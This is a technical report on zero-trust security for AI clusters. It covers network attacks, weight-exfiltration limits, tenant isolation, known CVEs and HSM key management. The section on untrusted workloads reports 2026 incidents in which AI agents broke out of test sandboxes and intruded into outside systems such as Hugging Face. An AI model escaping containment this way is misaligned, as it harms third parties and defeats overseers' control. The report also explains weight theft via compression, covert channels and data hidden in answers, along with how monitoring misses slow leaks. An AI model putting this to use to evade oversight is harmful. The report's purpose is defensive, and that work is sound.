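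Memory keys control access on a finer scale. When a program registers memory, the card generates a key for remote access, and another machine must supply both the key and the memory address to read or write that memory. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) noted that an attacker who guesses both can steal the contents or overwrite them. The attacker would also need to get packets accepted on somebody else's connection. The paper left actual attacks to future work.

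*NeVerMore* (2022) presents a tool that injects forged packets into other programs' RDMA connections from the same machine as the victim, without administrator rights. The attack works because InfiniBand and RoCE packets identify their destination connection but not their source connection, so a receiver cannot tell which of the sender's programs produced them. Ordinary sockets don't allow this because the operating system keeps each program's connections apart. The paper focuses on storage systems that use RDMA, which is a good reason not to assume that a fast storage network is safer than the scale-out network. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which builds an RDMA system for programmable network cards, reviews this research and concludes that memory keys and sequence-number checks are insufficient.

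These attacks all need a foothold inside the cluster. A malicious library in a training job provides one.

### One trust domain per job

An operator can give each sensitive job whole servers or racks, partition them from every other job, and use enforcement points to check whatever crosses that boundary to storage or management. Nothing polices traffic inside the boundary, and the machines there all trust each other.

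This gives up less security than it seems to. Run-42 already has a single identity on all its machines, and in some common training methods each machine receives the whole model, layer by layer, during every step. An attacker on one of those machines would get the weights even if the network checked each transfer perfectly. The main drawback is the number of servers inside one boundary. A job on 20,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 2,500 of them, and a flaw in any one exposes the job.

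Research on NVLink gives another reason not to let unrelated tenants share a rack. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) connected two older NVIDIA V100 GPUs and had one program send a hidden message, "Hello,NVLink!", to another by varying how busy the link was. The receiver timed its own transfers and read slow and fast ones as different bits. The programs needed no special privileges and did not have to share a GPU. *NVBleed* (2025) built a similar channel and a second one that uses NVLink's performance counters. Both papers mostly demonstrate programs that cooperate to get data past a barrier, and stealing a terabyte this way would be slow. But the timing also reveals something about another tenant's work, and encrypting the link would not hide it.

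### Enforcing policy on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors that can enforce access rules independently of its server. If the operator has locked the card so that the server cannot change its rules, an attacker who takes over the server's operating system still has to get packets past the card. For RDMA over Ethernet, DPUs enforce the rules at each machine's network connection, without a central firewall.

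The security company Akamai sells such a system for NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs. It claims "zero performance overhead" and enforcement at the full speed of the network, but publishes no measurements with the claim. The DPU's rules mostly control which machines may contact which others, so they can keep run-42 away from run-43's servers but can't check whether a permitted machine's read of a particular block of memory is justified. They also don't cover NVLink traffic, which doesn't pass through the DPU.

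*Noisy Neighbor* (2025), an independent study, examined a different weakness of these cards, which arises when containers share one RDMA card. It used BlueField-3 as its example. A malicious container can slow the others by filling the card's queues and caches or by choosing operations that require a lot of work from the card. Some of the attacks triggered more than 20,000 pause messages, which network equipment sends to make adjacent devices stop transmitting, so the congestion can spread. The paper proposes tracking each container's use of the card as a defence, but this is only a concept. The attacks don't steal data, but slowing one container can delay a large training job because the job has to wait for its slowest machine.

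### Encrypting the links

Encryption protects data from someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), its absence is the reason RDMA has mostly stayed inside single clusters. Four methods are available or on the way:

- MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic on one cable at a time, between neighbouring ports. Each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so a compromised switch can still read it.
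- IPsec encrypts internet packets from one machine to another, and so works with RoCE but not with native InfiniBand. Switches along the way see only the addresses.
- PSP, which Google designed, also encrypts from machine to machine. The network card does the work and the processor takes no part, which suits RDMA.
- NVLink encryption covers the links between accelerators. VentureBeat reports NVIDIA's claim that its Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the entire NVLink fabric, but cites no independent test.

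The evidence on speed is limited. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes IPsec as too slow for RDMA. It reports that another team's encryption on the network card achieved low delay and high throughput, but required particular hardware and was incompatible with IPsec. The paper's own solution encrypts traffic in programmable switches, which avoids new cards but leaves traffic between each server and its first switch unencrypted.

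Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker who is already on one of the machines. *NeVerMore*'s tool injected forged packets even into IPsec-protected RoCE connections, because IPsec authenticates the machine that sends a packet, and the attacker was on that machine.

In a single-tenant cluster in a guarded building, encrypting every internal link is therefore probably less urgent than keeping jobs apart. But when a job spans several sites, encryption should be required on the links between them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept or alter traffic on long-distance links, which may run over public infrastructure. Microsoft uses dedicated fibre for its multi-site training network, but a private cable still crosses land that its owner does not guard.

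### The management network

The management network is a likely way around all these divisions, because it reaches servers in every zone. Each server's BMC connects to it, usually through its own port, so BMC traffic may bypass both the DPU and the partitions. An attacker who controls one server's operating system may be able to reach that server's BMC through an internal connection, cross the management network to other BMCs, and boot their servers from a disk image of the attacker's choice.

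CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that the security firm Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025, let anyone who could reach a BMC's web interface take over the BMC without a password. The flaw was in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The firmware skipped the login for requests from the server's own internal address, but it read that address from a header that the sender could forge. Zero trust is meant to eliminate this kind of trust in internal addresses. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight GPUs.

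AMI released corrected firmware the same month. Each server manufacturer then had to add the fix to its own update, and operators had to take machines out of service to install it. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

Operators can limit the damage from the next such flaw before anyone finds it. The management switches should block traffic between BMCs, which don't need to communicate with each other. Administrators should reach BMCs only through a few hardened machines that require a security key and an approved request. BMCs also don't need a route to the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends classing the whole management network as "Tier-0", the protection level companies use for the servers that manage all user identities.

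### Limits on outbound bandwidth

An outbound bandwidth limit slows the theft of model weights if the other defences have failed and an attacker can already read them. It is useful because large models are large files. The example model, at one byte per weight, is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

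Anthropic adopted such limits, which it called preliminary, with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The company expected eventually to get the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Anthropic also reported a side benefit, which was that setting the limits required it to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

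The controls were still in place in August 2026, when Anthropic listed them among ten notable protections for weights. According to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which ones. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It has not published the rate limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security data centres, but they don't give a figure either.

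Outbound limits need to cover every route by which data can leave. Within a cloud, a thief might copy the weights directly from one storage account to another without crossing the cluster's gateway. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes a separate cloud policy that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Test environments need outbound limits too. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into other organisations' systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment left the models with internet access.

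Some legitimate traffic also looks exactly like theft. In the earlier example, training run-42 might save a 14-terabyte checkpoint every three hours. Copying each one to a second site takes a steady 10.4 gigabits per second, a thousand times the 10-megabit limit. The operator has to give these copies a separate path with a fixed destination, encryption and mutual authentication, and keep all other traffic off it. Facilities that don't need two-way connections may install data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction.

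### Why serving is harder than training

A training cluster has little reason to send much data outside, but a serving fleet sends data to outside users continuously. If the fleet generates one million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes of text each, its legitimate outbound traffic is 4 megabytes per second. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model could be copied out in about 2.9 days. A fleet-wide limit below that rate would cut off customers.

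Limits per machine work better. The same traffic spread over a thousand groups of accelerators comes to 4 kilobytes per second per group. If the operator allows each group twice that rate, a thief who controls one group needs about four years to send the model. But a thief who controls all the groups can send a different thousandth of the model from each and finish in a day and a half.

The operator therefore needs a limit per destination too. A customer's account should not receive data much faster than its requests would account for, no matter how many servers the data comes from. A thief can respond by opening many accounts, so limits on outbound traffic depend partly on how well the provider can tell real customers from fake ones.

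### Compression and slow leaks

The times above assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller a thief could make them. A company that serves a compressed model needs it to run fast immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. The researchers' method replaces groups of weights with the closest entries from a short list, repeats this for the remaining error, and then briefly retrains the restored model.

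Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam fell by only 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. They call the compression sixteenfold, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The example model already uses 8 bits per weight, so it would shrink about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes.

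| Outbound rate | 1 TB, uncompressed | 144 GB, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 32 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |

It is uncertain how well this carries over to the largest models. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might be compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. They infer this from how closely the restored numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the restored model. On the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2, their method scored 48.5 on the exam at about 1.5 bits per weight, well short of the roughly 70 that Qwen2's developer reports for the original. However, the team had also given this model far less repair training. A defender should still plan for sevenfold compression, and more is plausible.

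Brown and colleagues also consider a thief who has to hide the data inside normal-looking answers, because the provider inspects everything that leaves. The number of days he needs is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the data that each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer in which he can hide data. Suppose his accounts receive 1% of the example fleet's text and he can use a tenth of it. He then gets 4 kilobytes per second and needs 416 days for the compressed model, by which time the developer may have released a better one. Pictures, speech and video make his task much easier, since a single 1-megabyte image is as large as 250,000 tokens of text.

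Slowing a theft protects the model only if someone is monitoring the traffic. If the chance of detection each day is p, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. When p is 20%, theft of the uncompressed model at 10 megabits per second succeeds 13% of the time, and theft of the compressed model succeeds 74% of the time. If the monitoring never notices small, steady flows, p is zero and the theft eventually succeeds. The operator should therefore also cap the total that each machine and each account can send over weeks and months.

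Providers can also set stricter limits if they compress a model's answers before they leave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, studied how far this compression can go. Having a model rewrite its answer concisely and then encoding the rewrite reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. At that ratio, the example fleet would need only 120 kilobytes per second, and leaking the uncompressed model would take 96 days. This requires more computation, a small model outside the boundary to unpack the answers, and customers who accept rewritten answers.

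In their most extreme method, a large model corrects a small one by sending only ten yes-or-no answers to the small model's questions. On easier tests, this let the small model correctly answer 23% to 72% of the questions that only the larger models had answered correctly before. But much of the gain came from the small model's extra thinking. When it answered its own yes-or-no questions, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems.

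A provider can also check that its answers came from the model. If a hijacked server alters answers to hide stolen data in them, they may no longer match what the model would have produced. Anthropic's roadmap describes a prototype that runs this check on live traffic, and the company now signs all the token traffic inside its systems. Brown and colleagues discuss changing the weights periodically, so that pieces stolen in different months don't fit together. They favour a hidden watermark, which takes few resources, survives reasonably well and helps to prove where a stolen model came from.

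Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets. A customer's prompt is a few kilobytes, and the key to an encrypted backup of the weights is typically 32 bytes, which fits in a single packet.

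## Isolating jobs and tenants that share machines

Network partitions separate machines, but jobs on the same machine can still interfere with each other unless something on the machine keeps them apart. Operators have a strong reason to let jobs share machines because GPUs are expensive. According to slides from a March 2026 talk at the Southern California Linux Expo, one H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, costs $30,000 to $40,000, and renting a GPU costs $5 to $12 an hour.

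Jobs that share a machine may belong to different customers of a cloud provider or to different teams in one company. These customers or teams count as separate tenants if one should not be able to read the other's data. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among the parties on shared machines. Tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to keep their weights safe, and the operator has to protect the machines from the tenants' code. The methods below protect tenants from each other and the operator from tenants. They don't protect anyone from the operator. Trusted execution environments are meant to do that.

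### Five ways to divide a machine

A container packages a program with its libraries and gives it a private view of files, processes and the network. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, the GPU driver or the software that starts containers can therefore expose everything on the machine. Containers waste the least hardware because several of them can take turns on one GPU.

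A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel controls only that VM and needs another flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach others. Lightweight VMs such as Amazon's Firecracker leave out most of a full VM's simulated devices, which gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw. They also start in well under a second. Many have little or no GPU support, so they mainly suit code that runs on CPUs, such as the programs that an AI agent writes and tests.

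A full VM with GPU passthrough gets direct control of one or more whole GPUs. A part of the processor called the IOMMU restricts which memory each GPU can reach, so a tenant can't use their GPU to copy another tenant's data out of main memory. Programs run at close to normal speed because the hypervisor does not handle each GPU operation. But a tenant with direct control of a GPU may find a way to alter its firmware, and the next tenant would then be given the altered GPU. If the GPUs in a server share NVLink switches, the operator also has to partition the switches.

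NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven slices, each with its own memory and processing units. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, seven equal slices get about 10 gigabytes each, which leaves about 10 unused. MIG doesn't divide the server, so tenants who run in containers on separate slices still share a kernel and a driver, and an attacker who takes over the server can reach every slice. An operator can prevent this by giving each slice to a separate VM.

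The last method is to give each tenant a whole machine, or a whole rack if the rack's accelerators work as one unit. Tenants then share only the network, storage and management systems, and inherit anything the previous tenant left behind.

The cost of each method depends on job size. Suppose five tenants each run a small model that needs a seventh of a GPU, on servers with eight GPUs each.

| Method | What tenants share | What a flaw can expose | GPUs reserved for the five models |
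|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Kernel, driver and often the GPU | Everything on the machine | 1 |
| Lightweight VMs | Hypervisor, processor and main memory | Other VMs, if the flaw is in the hypervisor | 5, where the VM supports GPUs |
| Full VMs with passthrough | The same, plus any NVLink switches | Other VMs; later users of a GPU with altered firmware | 5 |
| MIG slices | GPU firmware and power; also kernel and driver if tenants use containers | Other slices, or the whole machine | 1 |
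| Whole machines | Network, storage and management systems | Later tenants, through leftover data or firmware | 40 |

At $5 per GPU-hour, the five models cost $5 an hour on one divided GPU and $200 an hour on five whole servers. A large training job such as run-42 fills its servers anyway, so giving it whole machines leaves almost nothing idle. Whole machines, the strongest form of separation, therefore add the least cost for the jobs that handle the most valuable weights. The choice is harder for notebooks and small experiments, but MIG slices inside VMs are a reasonable compromise.

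Sharing a GPU's memory also creates a risk that access permissions don't address. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on "Rowhammer" attacks, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits change in neighboring rows. On a GPU, this can damage another program's model and substantially reduce its accuracy. Error-correcting memory makes the attack harder by repairing single changed bits, so operators of shared GPUs should turn it on.

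### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

A flaw that NVIDIA fixed in 2025 shows why containers should not be the only barrier between tenants. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a machine's GPUs, and it scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity (The Hacker News, 2025). Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported it on 17 May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later.

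Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could take full control of the machine it ran on, letting an attacker steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine. Whenever a GPU container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a set-up step with administrator rights, and that step trusted input from the container. This violated the zero-trust rule that a privileged program must treat everything it receives from a workload as hostile.

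Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Sources disagree on whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, also fixes it. Wiz lists that version as vulnerable, while a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists it as the corrected version. Administrators can avoid relying on either source by checking which version of the toolkit each machine runs.

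The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2025-23266*, includes a CISA assessment that noted no exploitation. CISA made the assessment on 18 July 2025, a day after Wiz published its findings, so it gives little information about what happened later.

The admission policy in run-42's cluster would not have stopped this attack, because it rejects containers that request administrator rights and the malicious container did not need to request them. Keeping the machine off the internet would not have been enough either, because an attacker could get a poisoned image into a collection the company already used. Requiring every container to be signed by the company's own build system would block most such images, but not one that an attacker had altered before signing.

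Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and had used comparable weaknesses to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a VM, between tenants. It sells cloud security, but the repeated flaws support its advice. If each tenant had a separate VM with its own GPUs, an attacker who used CVE-2025-23266 would gain control of only their own VM.

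### Ray clusters that accepted jobs from anyone

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. AI developers use it to train, tune and serve models. According to *Security*, a page in Ray's documentation, anyone who can reach a cluster's dashboard or job interface can run any code on the cluster, so operators must enforce isolation outside Ray.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, which it describes as the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. The attackers found Ray clusters open to the internet and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024.

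The attackers in the second campaign looked for clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour. They held processor use to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard, which showed one compromised cluster using none of its GPU capacity. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, and by 10 November they were using GitHub instead.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers.

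Both campaigns used CVE-2023-48022, for which Ray's developers have never issued a direct fix. They dispute that it is a flaw because they designed Ray for closed networks that carry only trusted code. Their position is consistent, but it relies on trusting anything already on the network, which zero trust rules out.

Open-source Ray enforced no authentication on its dashboard or programming interfaces until November 2025, as Saglam (2025) acknowledges in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. From version 2.52.0, Ray can reject any request without the cluster's secret token. Saglam wrote that the feature would initially be opt-out, but VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* reports that version 2.52.0 leaves it off by default.

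Version 2.52.0 also fixes CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that lets attackers run code on Ray systems. CISA confirmed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were using it. The security firm Field Effect points out that Ray often comes as a Python package inside other AI software and doesn't appear in lists of installed applications, so companies may miss machines that need the update.

Even with token authentication turned on, everyone in a Ray cluster uses the same token, so requesters don't have separate identities. Ray also doesn't isolate the jobs within a cluster or limit what each developer can do there. An operator should therefore run a separate Ray cluster for each group of jobs that are allowed to access the same data, and place an enforcement point that checks each person's identity in front of the dashboard.

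### Flaws in model servers

Programs that serve models have had similar problems. Ray's components exchange Python objects in a version of the pickle format, which lets a message carry code that runs when the receiver unpacks it. vLLM, a popular open-source model server, also used pickle in an optional component that moves data between servers, and did not check who had sent the messages. An attacker who could reach that component could run code on the server. vLLM's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32444, in version 0.8.5 in April 2025. To prevent such attacks, programs inside a cluster must authenticate each other, and they should exchange data only in formats that can't carry code.

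Wiz found a group of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that together let an outsider without credentials take over the server, steal its models and alter its answers. NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07 in August 2025. Authentication at the gateway reduces this risk, but a public service still has to process text and files from strangers. The operator should therefore assume that someone will eventually take over a model server, and give each server only the permissions its task requires, as with run-42.

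VMs can't separate the customers of a single model server. The server processes requests from many customers together to keep its GPUs busy, using one program and one copy of the weights. A bug in that program can expose one customer's text to another, however well the operator has isolated the machine. A customer who can't accept this risk needs a dedicated copy of the model. If a copy occupies eight GPUs at $5 an hour each, it costs about $350,000 a year, even if the customer sends no requests.

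### Clearing a machine for the next tenant

Tenants who rent a whole bare-metal machine have no hypervisor between them and the hardware. They have administrator rights over the server and may be able to change its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn about attacks on UEFI, the firmware that starts a server and loads its operating system. Malicious code in UEFI, like malicious code in a BMC, can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks.

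A thorough reset takes seven steps:

1. The operator removes the machine from the old tenant's network partitions and connects it only to a separate network for cleaning.
2. The identity system revokes every credential that was on the machine, including login keys, storage tokens and workload identities.
3. The operator restarts the machine from a trusted image and overwrites its main memory and GPU memory.
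4. The operator erases the disks. Overwriting 30 terabytes at 5 gigabytes per second takes 100 minutes. If the disks were encrypted from the start, destroying the keys takes seconds.
5. The operator checks the firmware of the BMC, UEFI, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers, and replaces any version that isn't on an approved list.
6. Once the BMC's firmware has passed, the operator gives the BMC a new password and the machine a new certificate. An infected BMC could otherwise record the new password.
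7. The machine starts with a fresh operating system, passes a hardware test and joins the next tenant's partition.

Clearing GPU memory is the easiest of these steps to skip, because GPU drivers normally clear memory before another program gets it. But on bare metal the tenant controls the driver, so the operator has to clear the memory itself. Software can overwrite an H100's 80 gigabytes in about 25 milliseconds, so there is no good reason to skip this step.

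The Linux Expo slides mention a flaw that leaked 181 megabytes per language model query, which an attacker could use to reconstruct the answer. The number matches LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. LeftoverLocals affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple and other makers, but not NVIDIA's. The leaked data was in small, fast memory on the GPU chip, so a reset that overwrites only the GPU's main memory can miss it.

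Firmware is harder to check because infected firmware can report a false version number. The check has to start from a hardware root of trust, a component that the tenant cannot change. The operator also needs to compare the exact version with the approved list, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature from the manufacturer. Better still, the operator can prevent the server's operating system from changing firmware while a tenant is using the machine.

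If the reset takes 30 minutes, an eight-GPU server loses $20 to $48 in rental income each time it changes tenants, at the prices above. The reset takes up a fifth of the machine's total time after a two-hour experiment, but less than 0.1% after a month of training. Operators who need to switch quickly between tenants with short jobs can use VMs instead, which keep tenants away from the server's own firmware, but they still have to clear and check any GPU that a tenant controlled directly.

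### Treating the workload as untrusted

An operator should choose the barrier based on the code that will run, even if the person submitting it is trustworthy. A careful researcher can import a poisoned library or load a model file that contains hidden code. An AI agent writes new code as it works, so nobody can review all of it beforehand. The operator should run such code in a fresh VM with no credentials and no route to the internet, and delete the VM when the task ends. Any shared service that the VM can reach, such as a package repository, becomes part of the barrier and needs the same protection.

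In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems without authorisation during security tests run with the models' usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the sandbox (the agents' isolated environment), but the sandbox depended on a shared internal service with unknown flaws, and the company's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several earlier signs. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in an outside evaluator's environment and concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. OpenAI has since begun moving untrusted code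 into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls, so that one compromised service should not by itself give access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all tests with tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. It also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to keep API keys outside it, and to let the model look for weaknesses under close supervision before the real test.

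## Managing keys with hardware security modules

An attacker who breaks out of a container on a storage server may find only encrypted checkpoints and then look for the keys. On many systems, the keys sit in a configuration file or an ordinary program's memory, where the attacker can copy them. A hardware security module (HSM) prevents the most important keys from being copied this way.

### Inside the device

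An HSM is a small computer dedicated to protecting and using cryptographic keys. It can be a rack appliance, a card in a server or a single chip. It contains a processor, circuits for encryption and signing, a hardware random number generator and a little protected memory for a master key. If the protected memory has no room for other keys, the HSM can store them outside the module, encrypted under the master key.

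Programs reach the HSM through a narrow interface, often a standard called PKCS#11. A program logs in, specifies a key and requests an operation, such as decrypting 32 bytes. Each key has attributes that the HSM enforces, including whether the key may ever leave the device and whether it may be used to sign data, decrypt data or encrypt other keys. Users of the same key can also have different rights. In AWS CloudHSM, Amazon's HSM rental service, a user who receives a shared key can use it but can't delete, export or share it.

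An HSM's physical defences are designed for a thief who has the device and can try to take it apart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for tamper-proof monitoring of AI chips, distinguishes two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks after someone opens it, which helps only if the owner inspects it and can still replace the keys. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts before the attacker reaches the secrets. In an HSM, a fine wire mesh or other sensors detect drilling or opening, and the device erases its master key, which makes every key encrypted with it unreadable. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

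Some attacks don't require opening the case. An attacker can measure a chip's power use while it calculates and infer the key from the pattern. Petrie and Aarne describe another method, in which a voltage glitch timed to the moment a chip checks its firmware's signature makes the check pass when it should fail.

### The FIPS 140-3 levels

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. The standard has four levels:

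| Level | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, and self-tests; software alone can qualify | The cryptographic library of the Go programming language |
| 2 | Visible traces of physical tampering; access by role | Encrypted industrial disks from UDinfo |
| 3 | Strong tamper resistance, with erasure of keys if someone opens the case; separate identification of each operator | Thales' Luna T-Series HSMs |
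| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; multi-factor login | IBM's mainframe cards, under older versions of the standard |

FIPS security levels differ so much that "FIPS-validated" means little without the level. For example, NIST's official register, the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), lists physical security as not applicable for the Go library. A buyer who wants a tamper-resistant device has to ask for Level 3.

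Even Level 3 validation covers only the module. The article *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* on the independent blog 808bits (2026) points out that the tests do not cover the application that calls the module, the access rules around it or the people who hold the operator cards. Validated products have also contained serious flaws, including ROCA, which made some RSA keys guessable. A certificate applies to one exact firmware version, so installing an urgent security fix may leave an operator running unvalidated firmware, though the operator should usually install it anyway.

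FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in stages. Under NIST's schedule, the remaining 140-2 certificates moved to a Historical list after 21 September 2026, and federal agencies may use those modules only in existing systems. New 140-3 certificates last five years, or two if they are interim. The old devices themselves did not change, but replacements were scarce. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 614 completed certifications, with 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. A provider whose new module was still awaiting certification could switch to a validated product, keep the old module, or deploy the new one early. FedRAMP tells providers that choose either of the last two options to track the module as an open vulnerability.

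Private AI developers don't have to use validated modules unless a customer or contract requires them. Level 3 is still a sensible minimum for a root key, though it may not be enough against a state attacker.

### Three layers of keys

Envelope encryption means encrypting data with one key and then encrypting that key with another. A model's checkpoints might have three layers of keys:

- A root key stays inside the HSM permanently.
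- Each project has a key-encryption key, which the root key encrypts.
- Each shard has its own data key, which the project's key-encryption key encrypts. (A shard is one of the files that make up a checkpoint.)

Engineers call encrypting a key "wrapping" it. A wrapped key is useless without the key above it, so the storage system can keep it right beside the shard. When run-42, the training job from the earlier examples, saves a shard, it follows these steps:

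1. The job presents its workload identity to the key management service (KMS), the software that controls access to the HSM, and asks for a data key.
2. The KMS checks the policy. The HSM generates a random 256-bit key and returns it in both readable and wrapped form.
3. The job's machine encrypts the shard with the readable key. The usual method, AES-GCM, also produces a tag that exposes any later alteration by someone without the key.
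4. The machine stores the encrypted shard with its wrapped key, and erases the readable key from memory.

To read the shard, the job sends the wrapped key back to the KMS, which returns it unwrapped. The KMS can attach a label such as "run-42, step 90,000" when it wraps a key, and the HSM will then unwrap that key only if the request includes the same label. A policy can then let run-42 unwrap only its own keys, even though other runs in the project share the same key-encryption key.

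### Why the weights never pass through the HSM

The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes, split into 4,096 shards of about 488 megabytes each. If an HSM encrypted all the weights itself at 100 megabytes per second, it would need 5.6 hours. A full 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 39 hours, and run-42 writes one every three hours.

With envelope encryption, the HSM handles only 4,096 keys of 32 bytes each, 131 kilobytes in total. At 1,000 operations per second, it can unwrap them all in about four seconds. The machines encrypt and decrypt the shards in parallel on their own processors.

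Sending the weights through a cloud KMS would be no better. AWS KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per encryption request, so 2 terabytes would need 488 million requests. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 10,000 requests per second in most regions. At that rate, encrypting the weights would take 13.6 hours.

Restarts are a harder problem. If 10,000 machines each ask for all 4,096 keys, the HSM receives 41 million requests, and at 1,000 per second it needs 11.4 hours to answer them. Published limits give a wide range of results:

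| Key service | Operations per second | One machine, all keys | 10,000 machines, all keys | 10,000 machines, one key each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed HSM | 1,000 | 4.1 s | 11.4 hours | 10 s |
| AWS KMS, most regions | 10,000 | 0.4 s | 68 minutes | 1 s |
| AWS KMS, three largest regional quotas | 100,000 | 0.04 s | 6.8 minutes | 0.1 s |
| AWS KMS with keys in CloudHSM or outside AWS | 1,800 | 2.3 s | 6.3 hours | 5.6 s |
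| Customer's own pair of HSMs, in Thales' test | About 200 | 20 s | 57 hours | 50 s |

AWS will raise its standard quotas on request, but the 1,800 limit for CloudHSM key stores is fixed. The last row comes from Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, which measured the speed of serving AWS requests with customer-held keys. In other set-ups, Thales achieved about 500 to 940 operations per second while keeping response times within 250 milliseconds.

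The most direct remedy is to let each machine request only the key for the shard it loads, which follows the zero-trust rule of giving each machine no more access than it needs. The policy must then specify which machine loads which shard. When a crashed machine is replaced, or the job resumes on fewer machines, an outdated policy can block the restart. Operators may then be tempted to let every machine request every key. The restriction also offers less protection than it appears to in training methods that send the whole model through each machine.

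A second remedy is an intermediate key. The HSM unwraps one key for the whole checkpoint, and each machine uses that key to unwrap the 4,096 data keys. The HSM handles the 10,000 requests in ten seconds, but a 32-byte key that opens the entire checkpoint is now in the memory of 10,000 machines. Each checkpoint should therefore have its own intermediate key, so that a leaked key doesn't expose the other checkpoints.

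The operator can also put a cache in front of the HSM. The cache keeps each unwrapped key for, say, ten minutes and uses it to answer repeat requests, so 4,096 HSM operations can serve the whole cluster. An attacker who takes over the cache gets every key in it, and a machine may keep receiving keys for up to ten minutes after an administrator withdraws its permission. The HSM's log will also no longer show which machines received each key, so the cache needs its own access checks and log.

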